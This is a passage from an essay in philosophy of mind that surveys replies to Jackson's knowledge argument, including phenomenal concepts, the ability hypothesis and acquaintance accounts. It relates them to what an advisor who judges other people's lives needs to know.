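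Chalmers has tried to refute all such theories at once, with a dilemma about whatever feature of our psychology is supposed to explain Mary's ignorance. If this feature could not, even in principle, be deduced from a complete physical description of the world, the physicalist has replaced one mystery with another. If it could, Mary can learn all about the feature in her room, and it is unclear why seeing red should enlighten her. Papineau accepts that she can learn all about it, but says that she gains the new way of thinking only by being in the state, not by studying it. Howell suspects that this may just move the problem to the question of what first-person knowledge is. Sassarini doubts that anyone can state the objection about properties without assuming that physicalism is false.

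Neither side has a decisive argument, but the dispute matters less for an advisor than one might expect. On both views, there is a way of thinking about a feeling that the advisor's scientific data cannot supply and that normally takes experience to acquire. The dualist adds that people who can think about it this way know a further fact about the world.

Derek Ball and Michael Tye doubt that there are any concepts that a person can have only after having the relevant experience. Mary can think in her black-and-white room that seeing red is probably nothing like feeling hungry, and when she gets out she can say "I was right!" This suggests that she had the same concept all along. People who understand arthritis poorly can still have beliefs about it because they belong to a community that uses the word, and Mary could have the concept of seeing red in the same way, because her community talks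 about seeing red. Torin Alter replies that in the room she had the concept only by deferring to others, and that she masters it when she sees red.

### Marianna and the sky

In *What Mary Couldn't Know*, Nida-Rümelin (1995) uses the case of Marianna to show what such deference amounts to. Marianna, a participant in a psychological experiment, sees colours indoors before she sees the sky. She has heard how beautiful the sky is on a summer day. Of four slides, she finds the red one the most beautiful, so she picks it as the colour other people see when they look up.

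Marianna would deny that the sky looks red to other people, because her friends have always told her that it looks blue and she trusts them. But she also believes that it looks to them as the red slide looks to her. Nida-Rümelin says that Marianna believes *nonphenomenally* that the sky looks blue to people, because she uses the word "blue" as her community does, and believes *phenomenally* that it looks red to them. In normal life these beliefs go together, so nobody needs to ask which of them a speaker means.

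Seeing the slides lets Marianna ask which of these colours the sky has, and also lets her get the answer wrong. When she goes outside, she rules out red, green and yellow. David Lewis had objected that learning what an experience is like does not seem to rule out any possibility that was open before. Nida-Rümelin answers that Mary does rule something out, but that this is easy to miss because she gains the concept and applies it to other people at the same moment. *On Belief About Experiences* (Nida-Rümelin 1998) recommends that defenders of the knowledge argument talk about phenomenal belief instead of "knowing what it's like".

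Robert Stalnaker thinks the puzzling achievement comes earlier, when Marianna first sees the colours. This complaint seems fair to me. Her case shows that some ordinary true-or-false knowledge about other people requires the right concept, but not that acquiring the concept is itself learning a fact.

Marianna's case is encouraging for anyone who has the concept of an experience and wants to judge other lives, because they can learn a great deal from third-person data. Suppose she had already studied the physiological conditions under which things look "blue" to people. Once she finds out which of her own experiences is called "blue", what she learned becomes knowledge of who has that experience and when.

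But making the connection through words is risky. Nida-Rümelin discusses a hypothesis about the inheritance of colour blindness, according to which some people's retinal pigments are distributed unusually, so that red things look green to them and green things look red. They would still call tomatoes "red". An advisor who relied on what they said would attribute the wrong experience to them, while one who examined their eyes might not.

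### Knowing an answer and knowing an experience

The phrase "knows what it is like" is ambiguous, as the case of Marianna helps to show. Stoljar's *The Knowledge Argument and Two Interpretations of 'Knowing what it's like'* starts from the sentence "Alice knows where the conference is". If the conference is in Rio, the sentence may mean that Alice knows the answer to a question, namely that the conference is in Rio, or that she knows Rio itself. Other verbs favour one reading. "Alice wonders where the conference is" means that she is asking a question, while "Alice loves where the conference is" probably means that she loves the city.

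"Mary knows what it's like to see red" may mean that she knows a fact that answers the question "what is it like to see red?", or that she knows a type of experience. This distinction suggests a quick way to dismiss the knowledge argument. If Mary merely fails to know a type of experience, it doesn't follow that she is missing a fact, just as a person can know many facts about Rio without knowing Rio. If the issue is whether she can answer the question, she can, because she knows that seeing red is more like seeing grey, which she has done, than like playing the piano. Someone persuaded by the argument would then have confused the two readings.

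Stoljar thinks this response fails, because one can restate the argument so that it avoids the ambiguity. Let Mary know the type of experience already, as Marianna does after seeing the slides. She may still wonder whether it is the one she will have when she sees a tomato, and her physical knowledge doesn't seem to tell her. Nor is it enough that she knows some answer to the question. To know where to buy an Italian newspaper in New York, you need only one shop, but to know which Beatles albums are good, you need to know all the good ones. Linguists disagree about which sort of case a given phrase belongs to, so Stoljar drops the phrase. His final version says only that Mary could know all the physical facts, and know the type of experience, and still not know *some* fact that answers the question. If that is possible, materialism is in trouble. (Stoljar is not a dualist about this. He suspects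 that Mary doesn't know all the physical facts, because there are some that nobody has discovered.)

The ambiguity matters for the advisor even if it does not defeat the knowledge argument. Someone can know many answers about an experience without knowing the experience, so a theory that requires an advisor to know "what the life is like" should specify which kind of knowledge it means. Whether knowing what an experience is like is knowledge of a fact is still an open question in the philosophy of mind. *Mary and Propositional Knowledge* describes the view that Mary gains new propositional knowledge as the consensus, but rejects the two main arguments for it, one from the meaning of sentences about knowing what an experience is like and one from phenomenal belief.

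### Knowing more or less exactly

The discussion so far has assumed that a person either has a phenomenal concept or lacks it. Lee (2023), in *Knowing What It's Like*, argues that phenomenal knowledge comes in degrees. He defines a phenomenal concept as one that lets you think about what an experience is like. This definition leaves open whether you must have had the experience to have the concept, and he thinks you need not.

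Lee's main case is Ms. Scarlet, who leaves her black-and-white room for five minutes a day to look at 100 labelled chips in different shades of red, one of them scarlet. On the second day she often confuses scarlet with vermilion or crimson, but after 100 days she hardly ever does. On the usual picture, she acquired the concept of scarlet experience on the first day, so it doesn't explain what changed afterwards. He says her knowledge of what it is like to see scarlet became more exact.

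He also compares three experts. Professor Rainbow can imagine scarlet vividly. Professor Gray sees only in shades of grey but can work out that seeing scarlet is more like seeing grey than like hearing a trumpet. Professor Black has never seen anything. Gray seems to have a better grasp of scarlet than Black and a worse one than Rainbow, which is hard to explain if neither Gray nor Black has any grasp of it.

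Lee calls a concept "purer" the more precisely it characterizes the experience. He measures purity by the proportion of rival candidates for what the experience might be like that the concept rules out. Suppose there are only ten rivals to scarlet: seven other colour experiences, two sounds and a pain. Gray rules out the sounds and the pain, so his concept has a purity of 0.3. If you can rule out everything except vermilion and crimson, yours has a purity of 0.8. Rainbow's rules out all ten and has a purity of 1. From the concept alone, each person can know whatever is true of all the remaining candidates. Gray can know that seeing scarlet is a colour experience, but not that it is a reddish one.

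This does not commit Lee to saying that Gray knows what it is like to see scarlet. If you know only that a seminar starts some time this afternoon, you know approximately when it starts, but we wouldn't normally say you know when it starts. How exact your knowledge must be depends on the context, including what is at stake. Lewis never tasted Vegemite, but he may have known that it tastes more like soy sauce than like milk. In most conversations, that would be too little to count as knowing what Vegemite tastes like. Presumably we should demand more exact knowledge from an advisor choosing somebody's life than from a guest choosing a sandwich.

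I find the case of Ms. Scarlet less convincing than Lee does. Perhaps she knows exactly what scarlet is like each time she looks at the chip, and only her memory for it improves. Lee allows that concepts we form from an experience while having it might be perfectly exact. Gray's case has a different weakness, since someone could say that he knows how colour experiences relate to one another but can't think about how any of them feels. Lee argues in *Objective Phenomenology* that people can know facts about how experiences are structured without ever having had them. But he counts these as facts about what the experiences are like, and it does seem odd to say that Gray knows nothing about that.

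Purity is also an imperfect measure of what matters when judging a life. One advisor might rule out nearly every possibility for how an illness feels and still not know whether it hurts. Another might rule out far fewer but know that the illness is agonizing. This advisor is probably the better one to ask, despite having a less pure concept of the experience.

Lee's framework seems to imply that learning what an experience is like means ruling out possibilities, as Marianna does when she sees the sky. But he points out that his conclusion would be even more plausible if knowing what an experience is like were the ability to recognize, imagine and remember it, because people clearly do these things more or less well.

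## Is knowing what an experience is like a set of abilities?

Physicalists who say that Mary thinks of an old fact under a new concept must explain that concept. Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis thought they could answer Jackson without doing so. On their view, knowing what red looks like is more like knowing how to swim, which people don't expect to learn from a book. It does not consist in having a thought about any fact, old or new.

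### The proposal

Nemirow developed the idea in his 1979 doctoral dissertation and published a short version in 1980, in a review of a book by Thomas Nagel. He argued that some understanding consists in acquiring abilities rather than grasping facts. The New Atlantis quotes his example: "I understand the experience of seeing red if I can at will visualize red." By 1990 he was equating this sort of understanding with a single piece of know-how, namely how to imagine the experience.

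Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, took the idea from Nemirow and added to the list of abilities. His example is Vegemite, a yeast spread. Someone who has never tasted it can study its chemistry for years without learning what it tastes like, but will find out from one mouthful. Lewis thought that they can then recognize the taste when it comes again, imagine it, and use their imagination to predict their own behaviour, such as whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. In Lewis (1988), *What Experience Teaches*, the abilities are to remember, imagine and recognize the experience.

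Sam Coleman, in *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten*, illustrates these abilities with Jill, who tastes wasabi for the first time. Afterwards she can remember the taste. If she forgets when she first had it, she can still conjure up the taste, which is imagining it. She can also imagine it combined with other tastes she knows, and so work out that she probably wouldn't like chips with wasabi. If someone sneaks wasabi into her food, she will recognise the flavour, even if she never learned its name.

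This proposal does not require the abilities to come from having had the experience. Lewis called experience "the best way or perhaps the only way" of finding out what an experience is like (quoted in *What Imagination Teaches*), and he meant to leave other ways open. The Vegemite passage makes an exception for artificially produced "counterfeit traces" of the experience. Lewis later allowed that magic, or neurosurgery far beyond what is now possible, might give a person the same abilities. *Knowing What It Is Like* (Cath 2024) therefore counts him among those who reject the principle that you can know what it is like to do something only if you have done it. On Lewis's view, lessons fail because they happen not to give creatures like us these abilities. If something else did, a person could know what grief is like without having lost anyone.

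### Information and possibilities

Lewis's case depends on the idea that gaining information means ruling out possibilities. A traveller who learns that the train leaves from platform four can rule out every possibility in which it leaves from another platform. Mary's lessons have already let her rule out every possible world that differs physically from ours. So if seeing red gives her more information, there must be possible worlds that match ours physically but differ in how red looks to people, and seeing red must rule some of them out. Lewis accepted this reasoning, and wrote that if materialists granted the existence of such possibilities, "That would be defeat." He therefore denied that Mary rules out anything when she sees red. He called the opposing view the hypothesis of phenomenal information.

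Lewis also argued that phenomenal information would be as great a mystery for any other science as it is for physics. Mary's story would go the same way whatever subject she studied, so it doesn't reveal a gap in physics in particular. Suppose dualists are right and there is a complete science of the non-physical side of the mind. Mary could master that too from black-and-white textbooks and still not know what red looks like. Similarly, lessons on some non-physical aura of Vegemite would tell us no more about its taste than lessons on its chemistry. Phenomenal information would have to be independent of everything that anyone could teach in a lesson. Lewis concluded that no lessons of any kind can teach what an experience is like, which is what we should expect if Mary lacks an ability.

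A dualist can accept most of this. They can say that some truths about experience can be known only by people who have had the experience, and that students of a science of the mind would need to have certain experiences to learn its basic vocabulary. But Lewis's argument removes one apparent advantage of dualism, since positing non-physical facts doesn't by itself explain why Mary can't learn them from her books.

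To make the alternative plausible, Lewis described a machine with two parts. One part is a data bank that stores what people tell it, reasons with it and answers questions. The other makes a template of any pattern it is shown, which it uses to recognize the pattern later. There is no reason to expect the machine to have a third faculty that builds templates from stored descriptions. If it has a full description of a pattern but no template, it lacks an ability. When it sees the pattern, it gains the ability but no information, and Lewis suggested that people might be like this. He added that one could say the machine had lacked information "in usable form". This concedes more than it seems to, because physicalists who talk about old facts under new concepts could describe Mary in the same words.

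Stoljar, in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience*, explains that Lewis did not try to refute the hypothesis of phenomenal information. Lewis held that we can describe Mary as gaining either phenomenal information or abilities, and that if the second description is available, her case does not threaten physicalism. Stoljar finds this too quick, because Lewis treated the first description as gratuitous metaphysics, yet Mary's case impresses people who hold no metaphysical views.

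Stoljar finds a better answer in a 1995 paper by Lewis, who suggested there that ordinary thinking about the mind includes the principle dualists rely on, that having an experience reveals its nature. Lewis rejected the principle, but if we hold it without noticing, that would explain why we feel that Mary gains more than abilities. Stoljar doubts that ordinary thinking includes anything so extreme.

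Lewis's own theory of knowledge, published in 1996, raises a further difficulty. According to this theory, you know whatever holds in every possibility that your evidence leaves open, and your evidence leaves open only those possibilities in which your experience and memory match your actual ones. Suppose that Mary's red experience is a brain state, as Lewis believed. Robert Stalnaker and Wolfgang Schwarz pointed out that she would then be in that brain state in every possibility left open, so it seems she could know that she was in it just by looking at a tomato. Experience would then reveal its own nature, which Lewis denied. Stoljar replies that two experiences can match by playing the same role in a person's psychology, even if different states underlie them. This fits how Lewis defined experiences and seems to answer the objection.

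### What Lewis did not deny

Cath sets out the ability hypothesis, as most people understand it, in three steps:

1. To know what an experience is like is to know how to imagine, remember and recognize it.
2. To know how to do these things is to have certain abilities, which do not involve any knowledge that something is the case.
3. So knowing what an experience is like does not involve any such knowledge.

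Schwarz thinks this misrepresents Lewis. In a blog post, *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, he concedes that Lewis wrote that knowing what an experience is like "isn't the possession of any kind of information", but argues that by "information" Lewis meant only the exclusion of possible worlds. Elsewhere in the same paper, Lewis agreed that Mary learns things about her own situation, such as that she is now seeing colours, which was not true before, and that she can now wonder whether other people have *this* experience when they see tomatoes. He also thought it plausible that she gains new concepts, but he didn't think any of this amounted to knowing what red looks like. People who learn Russian also gain new means of representing things, and nobody supposes that there are special facts only Russian speakers can know.

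In 1994, Lewis listed the suggestions that Mary gains know-how, acquaintance or new means of representation, and said that they "need not be taken as rival alternatives", which supports Schwarz. Schwarz concludes that the ability hypothesis is not refuted by the objection that Mary learns some truth or other. A critic must show that someone can have the abilities without the knowledge or the knowledge without the abilities, or that nobody can gain the abilities without ruling out possible worlds.

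This reading makes Lewis's view more plausible but less powerful. A comment under the post points out that if the hypothesis is compatible with Mary's learning various truths, it cannot answer the knowledge argument by itself. Lewis would also need to claim that none of these truths rules out a possible world.

### Knowing without the abilities

Michael Tye tried to show that someone can know what an experience is like without having the abilities. In his example, Mary is looking at a rose of a specific shade, red17. Human memory for colour is coarse, so she won't be able to imagine exactly that shade later, or to tell it from red15 or red19 when she sees it again. But while she is looking at the rose, she surely knows what it is like to see red17.

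Nemirow replies that Mary has a relevant ability while she is looking at the rose (quoted in Qiu 2020, *A Narcissism of Small Differences*). She can distinguish it from samples of red16 and red18 held next to it. If she couldn't, we would say only that she knew what some broader band of reds was like. Nanay (2009), in *Imagining, Recognizing and Discriminating*, adds that a week later she can no longer do this, and no longer knows what red17 is like either.

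The reply works, but it changes the view. Comparing two samples in front of you is a different ability from the ones Nemirow and Lewis originally listed, which Mary was meant to keep after the experience. And when she looks at the rose with no samples nearby, it is natural to think she knows the colour because she is aware of it, regardless of what she could do with a colour chart. Earl Conee, who thinks Mary gains acquaintance with the experience, builds on this thought, arguing that even a person with no ability to imagine colours would know what it is like to see red while looking at something red. Nanay doubts that any human who can see colours lacks the capacity for colour imagery, though he grants that some people may be unable to produce images at will.

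Nanay objects to any version of the ability hypothesis that requires recognition. Some people who go blind late in life can still visualize red and claim to know what it is like to see it. We have no reason to doubt them, but they cannot recognize red because they are blind.

One could reply that the blind person would recognize red if they saw it. Nanay thinks this sets too low a standard for having an ability. By that standard, we would all have the ability to travel at the speed of light, and Mary could already recognize red in her room, since she would recognize it if she had the skills she gained later. Nanay's objection seems too hasty. A pianist in a house without a piano can still play the piano, because she lacks only the instrument, just as the blind person lacks only the sight of red. Mary, in her room, lacks more than that, because if someone showed her unlabelled colour slides,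 she would be no better off than Marianna, who picked the wrong one for the sky.

### Martha and the missing shade

The best-known objection in the other direction is Conee's 1994 case of Martha. Martha is very good at visualizing a shade she has never seen when it falls between two shades she has seen. She has seen burgundy and fire-engine red but not cherry red, and someone tells her that cherry red lies between them. She can now imagine cherry red whenever she likes, but she hasn't done so yet. Conee says she doesn't know what it is like to see cherry red until she imagines it. If he is right, being able to imagine an experience is not enough for knowing what it is like.

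*The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument* (Raymont 1999) gives a more everyday version. Sally wants mauve wallpaper, and the shop has samples of Dusty Mauve and Country Club Mauve but not of a shade between them. The clerk suggests that she imagine it. She could, but never does. Raymont points out that we are all in Sally's position with a huge number of colours, shapes and sounds, which we could work out from past experience but never will.

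One response is that Martha and Sally don't have the same ability as someone who has seen the shade, because they need an extra step. A tall man can touch a basketball net from the floor, and a shorter one can touch it if he first stands on a chair, but we wouldn't say they have the same ability. Raymont replies that fetching the chair is a separate action from touching the net, whereas Sally's working out the missing shade is the same thing as her imagining it, so no further step remains. It also doesn't matter that she goes about it differently from someone who has seen the shade, just as two people with arms of different lengths can both wave goodbye.

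Martha is a serious problem for Nemirow's version. A defender of Nemirow could also insist that she knows what cherry red is like, since she can imagine it at any time. But we wouldn't say that somebody knows the product of 17 and 23 merely because they could work it out in their head.

Conee thought that Lewis's version survives, since Lewis also required the ability to remember the experience, and Martha can't remember an experience she has never had. Raymont argues that this makes the view too strict. If Sally looked up and saw the third shade on the wall, she would know at once what it was like, even though she had no earlier experience of it to remember. If any one of the abilities is enough instead, then the ability to imagine is enough, and the original problem returns. Lewis might answer that the relevant ability is the ability to remember the experience from now on, which Sally could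 acquire when she first sees the shade. But a shade like Tye's red17, which is too fine for anyone to retain in memory, would still be a problem.

### Recognizing what one has never had

Some critics used blindsight to argue that the ability to recognize is not enough for knowing what an experience is like. People with blindsight can pick up visual information about objects in front of them without consciously seeing them, so they can recognize objects without knowing what it is like to see them. Raymont rejects this argument because the ability hypothesis requires the ability to recognize experiences, which a person with blindsight may lack.

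Raymont prefers a problem that William Molyneux put to John Locke. A man who has been blind from birth can tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If he gained his sight, could he tell which was which just by looking? If so, Raymont argues, the man could recognize the visual experience of a cube before he had ever had one, and so before he knew what it was like.

Raymont thinks that studies of adults who gained their sight through surgery support the view that the man would succeed. But these patients needed practice, and Janet Levin has suggested that they acquired the ability to recognize shapes while practicing. Raymont thinks it more likely that their eyes and brains were still adjusting. He puts more weight on a 1979 experiment in which Andrew Meltzoff and Richard Borton gave 29-day-old babies one of two differently shaped pacifiers to suck without letting them see it. When the babies then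 saw both shapes, they tended to look longer at the one they had sucked. Babies of that age do not explore objects with their hands, so they presumably had no chance to learn how touch and sight go together.

It is a big step from where a baby looks to an ability to recognize a type of experience. The babies may have recognized a shape by a new route, which is close to what Raymont himself said about people with blindsight. The argument also doesn't apply to colours, because no other sense detects them. Raymont acknowledges this, but replies that one could rewrite Mary's story with shapes.

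### Telling experiences apart

Nanay thinks the hypothesis needs a different ability. Being able to imagine an experience isn't enough, even if we set Martha aside, because anyone with a wild enough imagination can imagine being a bat and get it completely wrong. D. H. Mellor, who accepted the ability hypothesis but not physicalism, dealt with this problem by requiring that you imagine the experience correctly, in a way that would make you recognize it when you had it. Nanay thinks blind people are counterexamples to any recognition requirement, so he proposes that knowing what an experience is like is being able to distinguish having or imagining it from having or imagining any other experience.

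Blind people who can visualize meet this condition, because they can tell imagining red from imagining blue. So do people who can see but not visualize, because they can tell two colour samples apart. Nanay says Martha does not meet it yet. After she hears where cherry red lies, she would still have to picture it and compare it with, say, rubine red before she could tell it from every other shade. He compares her to someone who can't speak Swahili but could learn it by taking a course.

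The definition has some consequences that Nanay accepts:

- Someone who has tasted Marmite and Vegemite only in imagination, and has got the two names the wrong way round, still knows what both taste like. They have only mislabelled them.
- A person with a superb palate who takes a first sip of Sonoma Valley Pinot Noir doesn't thereby know what that wine tastes like, even if they can tell this sip from any other. They would have to be able to tell Sonoma Valley Pinot Noirs in general from other wines.
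- When Mary sees the rose she learns what that particular shade is like. She learns what red is like only after seeing many reds.

These verdicts seem right. But the first would not reassure anyone relying on such a person to judge other lives, since that person could make the same kind of mistake as Marianna.

The proposal also has a difficulty that Nanay doesn't discuss. Someone who can see colours but not imagine them might have looked at a red rose yesterday. Today she can distinguish having a red experience from having others only in the sense that she would if she had one. Nanay refused to count this kind of ability when he discussed the blind person's recognition. If he refuses here too, his proposal implies that she stops knowing what red is like whenever she looks away from it. If he accepts it, he loses his main reason for replacing recognition. Qiu, whose paper appeared in an undergraduate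 journal, makes the more cautious claim that being able to tell an experience apart from others is necessary for knowing what it is like.

### Is know-how knowledge of facts?

The objections so far concern which abilities Mary needs. In a 2001 paper, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson attacked the distinction between knowing how and knowing that, on which the hypothesis rests. They argued that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge that something is the case. On their view, you know how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that you know is a way for you to ride, and you think of it in a suitably practical manner. If they are right, Mary's new know-how is knowledge of a truth.

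The simplest reply is to drop the claim about know-how and say only that Mary gains abilities, as Nanay does. Ability and know-how are certainly different, since a pianist who has lost her arms may still know how to play. But Stoljar describes a dilemma for this reply. Either Mary already knew, in her room, the truths that make up knowing how to imagine red, or she didn't. If she did, she gains an ability but no knowledge when she comes out, and the hypothesis no longer explains why she seems to *learn* something. If she didn't, she gains knowledge of a truth, which the hypothesis denies.

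In 2009 Cath chose the second option. On his version, Mary is in a new state of propositional knowledge, but the proposition is one she already knew and now thinks of in a practical way. This preserves the idea that she learns how to do something. It also makes the ability hypothesis a view on which she knows an old fact in a new way, and Lewis spent much of *What Experience Teaches* arguing that such views miss the point.

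Stoljar thinks that Lewis should choose the first option, and take "knowing what it is like" to mean knowing a type of experience, not knowing the answer to a question. Lewis seems to have meant this, since he wrote that the words "what experience E is like" stand for E itself. Mary might then gain an ability that counts as knowledge because it is a way of knowing that type of experience, even if it isn't know-how. This reply is ingenious, but it makes the ability hypothesis very similar to the view that Mary gains acquaintance.

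Brian Loar raised a different problem, about sentences in which a description of how something feels is only one part. When a person says "migraines feel like this", perhaps they are only displaying an ability to recognize or imagine the feeling. But they can also think "if migraines feel like this, my mother must have been very brave". Here they are drawing a conclusion from a hypothesis about how migraines feel, without claiming that the hypothesis is true. So the words "migraines feel like this" seem to contribute something that could be true or false, which an ability cannot be.

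On Schwarz's reading, Lewis can reply because he allowed that Mary gains new concepts and new thoughts about *this* experience, and such a thought can appear after an "if" like any other. This reply would not help anyone who held that Mary gains only abilities. It also raises the question of why we should identify knowing what an experience is like with the abilities when new thoughts come with them.

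### What do the abilities rest on?

Coleman grants for the sake of argument that what Mary gains is a set of abilities, but argues that this doesn't tell us whether she learns a fact. Lewis himself pointed out that some abilities consist entirely of information. For example, all you need to be able to open a combination lock is the combination. So his view also requires that Mary's abilities are not of this kind, and Coleman thinks only comparisons support this claim. Nemirow compared knowing what an experience is like to being able to wiggle one's ears, Lewis to using chopsticks, and Mellor to riding a bicycle, and nobody thinks that textbooks leave out a non-physical fact about cycling.

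Coleman then asks why textbooks can't teach a person to ride. A beginner who has mastered the physics of bicycles will still fall off, because they don't yet know how balancing feels. They learn which sensation means they are about to topple and which means the bicycle is upright, and they try to keep the upright feeling. Practised cyclists have stopped noticing these sensations. If this is how people learn to ride, then the cyclist has to find out what certain experiences are like, just as Mary does. Anyone who thinks that the cyclist learns no fact must therefore already have decided that Mary learns none, so the comparison can't settle whether she does.

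One could dispute the example, since the body might learn to balance without the rider needing to know how it feels. Lewis also argued, without relying on the comparisons, that no science could teach Mary what she is missing. But that shows at most that she lacks something lessons can't convey, and a dualist agrees. Coleman seems right that calling this thing an ability doesn't rule out that a fact comes with it.

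According to Qiu, John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter object to the ability hypothesis that Mary gains her abilities because she has learned what seeing colours is like, so gaining them can't be what the learning consists in. It does sound natural to say that Jill can recognize wasabi because she knows what it tastes like. Qiu answers that no time passes between Mary's seeing red and her gaining an ability. But one thing can explain another without coming before it. A better answer for Lewis is that we also say people can swim because they know how to, without supposing that their knowledge is anything more than the ability.

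### How the view stands

The ability hypothesis was the first major reply to the knowledge argument. According to Coleman, most defenders of physicalism now prefer other replies. But Jackson used the hypothesis in 2003 to complete his case against his own earlier argument, and Nemirow defended it again a few years later. Coleman thinks the debate had stalled by then, because each side just reports a different intuition about cases such as Martha's.

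Stoljar has a more damaging objection, which doesn't depend on such intuitions. The ability hypothesis concerns experiences that are new to a person, but his restated version of the knowledge argument doesn't require a new experience. Marianna has the abilities regarding blue once she has seen the slides, but she can't tell from them how the sky looks to other people. The ability hypothesis therefore looks inadequate as a complete reply to the knowledge argument.

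The ability hypothesis is more plausible as an account of only one thing people mean by "knowing what it is like". Cath concludes that it can at best describe the sense in which Mary knows a type of experience, not the sense in which she knows the answer to a question about it. Philosophers who reject the hypothesis as a definition can still use it to explain how people keep this knowledge after the experience ends, since a person who can no longer imagine, remember or recognize a taste has probably forgotten what it was like.

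## Is knowing what an experience is like acquaintance with it, or a mixture?

Conee thinks that someone looking at a red rose already knows what red looks like, whatever her abilities. This suggests a comparison with knowing a city or a person, which also takes more than having the right information.

Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) distinguishes knowledge of truths, which is knowing that something is the case, from knowledge of things. We know some things only by description, which depends on knowing truths. For example, you may know the oldest person in Peru only as whoever is oldest there. But you are acquainted with anything you are directly aware of, and Russell thought that acquaintance depends on neither inference nor knowledge of truths. When you look at a table, you are acquainted with the colour you see, and learning that it is crimson and bright doesn't improve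 your knowledge of the colour itself.

As Giustina points out in *Introspective Knowledge by Acquaintance*, "knowledge by acquaintance" can mean either direct awareness itself or the beliefs that this awareness produces. Russell meant the awareness, but most philosophers who use the phrase today mean the beliefs, and some think Russell confused the two. Feigl also disagreed with Russell, since he didn't count a bare feeling as knowledge.

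Giustina defends Russell on the ground that two people can share all their propositional knowledge and still differ in what they know. Suppose a friend who has never been through a break-up tells you "I know how you feel", because he once supported somebody else through a similar time and heard about it in great detail. You are grateful, but you think he can't really know. Giustina offers this only as an illustration, because the end of a relationship is much more complicated than a single felt quality. A sceptic could agree that the friend is missing something but deny that it is knowledge, since knowing a thing seems to require thinking of it in some way. Atiq (2021), in *Acquaintance, knowledge, and value*, likewise argues that acquaintance with a sensible quality is knowledge in its own right and not only a means to other knowledge. Kriegel says in *What Is Knowledge by Acquaintance?*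 that the idea still meets with resistance and disregard.

### Conee's reply to Jackson

In 1994, Earl Conee used Russell's idea of knowledge by acquaintance to answer the knowledge argument. He held that such knowledge requires a person to be familiar with the known thing in "the most direct way" possible (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The most direct way to become aware of a felt quality is to experience it, so Mary cannot know the look of red by acquaintance until she sees something red and is directly aware of how it looks.

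This gives physicalists a simple account of Mary's progress. Suppose the felt quality of red experiences is a physical property. Mary can learn everything about it in her room, including who has experiences with it and when. When she leaves, she becomes acquainted with the property but learns no further truth about it. Conee's view also explains why Martha doesn't know what cherry red is like until she visualizes it, because she isn't acquainted with it before then.

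This view leaves physicalists with something to explain. Brie Gertler objected in 1999 that dualists, unlike physicalists, can explain why having an experience is the most direct way to know its felt quality. If the quality is a property of brains, it isn't obvious why having a brain with that property should be a better way to know it than examining such a brain in a laboratory. In *Acquaintance, parsimony, and epiphenomenalism* (Gertler 2019), she notes that most dualists and some physicalists now agree that Mary needs acquaintance, and argues that these physicalists will find it harder to defend their view as the simpler one.

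A dualist can also accept everything Conee says about acquaintance but deny that acquaintance is all Mary gains. In Torin Alter's version of this reply, acquaintance with the quality enables her to learn a new truth, that an experience has *that* quality.

John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter agreed that acquaintance leads to new factual knowledge, but did not think that this refutes physicalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that we can't tell beliefs apart properly without considering the believer's "modes of acquaintance", the ways she is acquainted with the things her beliefs are about. On this view, someone who believes that lemons are sour because she has tasted one may have a different belief from someone who has only read it, although the same fact makes both beliefs true. So when Mary sees red, she enters a new relation to a property she had studied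 for years, and so gains a new belief about it.

In *Re-acquaintance with qualia*, Bigelow and Pargetter (2006) conclude that the knowledge argument fails against materialism but shows that we are acquainted with our own mental states in distinctively first-person ways. Their position is therefore a version of the view that Mary knows an old fact in a new way. On Conee's view, by contrast, Mary has no new belief, or none that matters to what she has learned.

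### Why acquaintance is not an answer

The main difficulty for Conee is that seeing red does not by itself tell anyone what seeing red is like. In *What Acquaintance Teaches*, Grzankowski and Tye change the story so that Mary can go where she likes, but has worn contact lenses since birth that let her see only in black and white. One day the lenses dissolve, and she wakes up in a room she painted herself. If the paint cans were mislabelled, she might look at a green wall and think "so this is an experience of red!" She would be acquainted with green but have a false answer to the question of what it is like to see red. Or she might look at a red wall and form no thought about it, and so have no answer. They conclude that to know what it is like to see red, Mary must know a true and suitable answer to that question.

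It is surprisingly hard to find an answer that she could not have known before. Since Tye denies that she lacked any of the relevant concepts, a special concept of red experience won't help. Grzankowski and Tye then consider whether she needs to think "*this* is an experience of red" about the right thing:

- If any red experience will do, Mary can point at a scan of somebody else's brain, and this doesn't tell her what she wants to know.
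- If it has to be her own experience, suppose that a machine records her brain while she looks at a rose, and that somebody then erases her memory of the rose and gives her new lenses. When she watches the recording, she can truly say "this is my experience of red" and still wish she knew what it was like.
- If it has to be an experience she is having now, the condition is too strict, because people who have tasted pineapple know what it tastes like even when they are not eating any.

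They therefore look at how Mary arrives at an ordinary answer instead of looking for a special one. Suppose that the forgetful Mary, now watching the screen, believes she is on a video call with a friend. The person on the screen says "this experience is amazing", and Mary agrees. She had the same thought about the same experience when she was looking at the rose, and she knew then what red was like. Her earlier thought rested on her own acquaintance with red, while her present thought rests on testimony. So an answer gives her knowledge of what red is like only if her acquaintance is her reason for believing it. It isn't enough for the experience to cause the belief by accident, for instance by setting off an abnormality in her brain.

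This makes knowing what something is like different from most knowledge of answers. If you know that Jerry ate the cake, you know who ate the cake, however you found out. Grzankowski and Tye reply that questions about what an experience is like are close to questions about how it feels, and that knowing *how* sometimes depends on the way a person came to know. They borrow Berit Brogaard's example of Tim, a scholar who has read a great deal about skiing. He knows that beginners should slow down by bringing the tips of their skis together, but he doesn't know how to ski until he has spent ten days on the slopes. The parallel is helpful, but someone who thinks that knowing how to ski is simply an ability will say that Tim lacked the ability and that the source of his beliefs was irrelevant.

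Grzankowski and Tye's account also seems closer to Conee's than it first appears. If Mary can know the same answer before and after her lenses dissolve, what she gains is the acquaintance and whatever beliefs she now bases on it. Conee could accept this and say that the disagreement is mostly about what the words "knows what it is like" require. Those requirements may vary with the occasion. Grzankowski and Tye describe a nervous volunteer whose friends have told him that seeing red is like having frightening hallucinations. Mary, still wearing her lenses, can reassure him that it is a lot like seeing orange, and they think it natural to say here that she knows what seeing red is like.

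Tye himself has moved between the rival accounts. In 2000 he proposed that a person knows what an experience is like if they are introspecting it and know that it is like *this*, or if they have Lewis's abilities. By 2009 he was defending acquaintance as the right reply to Jackson, and his paper with Grzankowski adds that such knowledge also requires an answer.

### How the accounts might fit together

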